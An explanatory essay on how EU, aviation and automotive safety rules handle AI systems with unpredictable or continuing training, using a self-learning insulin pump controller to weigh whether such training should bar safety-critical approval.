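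Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address, but postpones those rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A model already on sale before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't settle whether a pump rewriting its own dosing policy counts as a design change.

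Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the July amendment, machinery, which have their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. For medical devices, the Commission can limit requirements that device law already covers equally well.

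According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, European device law has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that continue to learn. The proposed reform of that law would introduce change control plans, which the AI Act already allows, but these would cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies for approval. They would therefore be hard to use for a learner whose final behaviour nobody can forecast.

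In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation and therefore needs continuing assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them, and assumes that the model is frozen at approval.

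EASA is now turning that guidance into rules. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* describes the first proposal, from 2025, as covering supervised and unsupervised learning, with no mention of reinforcement learning. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The distinction between learned and learning systems depends on when learning happens, not where the reward comes from, so a controller trained on its own votes and then frozen counts as learned.

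The main documents for road vehicles are voluntary standards. UL 4600 covers the safety of autonomous products and centres on a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that sets objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements older standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without any fault. Neither appears to treat self-generated rewards as a separate problem, but both are broad enough to cover them, so a manufacturer using such rewards would have to explain in the safety case why the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

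### Should unpredictable training rule out a use?

Some people think nobody should put a system in charge of lives if its makers couldn't predict what training would produce. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a related argument from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions, and says that calling something AI doesn't justify accepting less control over it.

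The opposing view is that only the finished system matters. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work. Passengers trust pilots because of tests, supervised practice and experience, though nobody can inspect a pilot's brain. Some engineering standards accept a similar argument for machines. Zhao and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and EN 50129, for railway signalling, both allow "proven in use" arguments based on operating records.

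This second view is strongest for a small, frozen system. Suppose the pump controller's inputs are limited to 361 glucose readings, 21 rates of change and 201 levels of active insulin. A computer could check all of the roughly 1.5 million combinations against the dose limit. If they all pass, the controller meets that limit whether its training was orderly or chaotic. A ban on unpredictable training would exclude this controller for no safety benefit. Applied consistently, it would also exclude many networks trained on correct answers, because their behaviour can depend on the random seed too.

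The comparison with people is weaker. A driving test can be short because examiners know a great deal about how people who pass it later drive, but they have no such knowledge of policies trained on their own confidence. Human errors are also more varied. If 100,000 patients each run an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of a serious dosing error, about 10 will suffer one, and rarely more than 20. If they all use the same controller, and it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault that affects everyone, the expected number harmed is still 10, but the fault would harm all 100,000.

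The training process matters most when the acceptable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. The manufacturer then needs other evidence, and unpredictable training removes much of it. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a machine-learning component therefore uses evidence from both trials and the component's development. A manufacturer can compensate for poor evidence about training with an exhaustive check or a verified fallback, but not by arguing that people are also opaque.

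The argument for judging only the finished product does not apply to a pump that keeps learning in use without such a fallback, because its training is still under way and there is no finished product. Unless the manufacturer can predict how that learning will change the pump's behaviour, a regulator has good reason to refuse approval, however well the pump performed in its trials.
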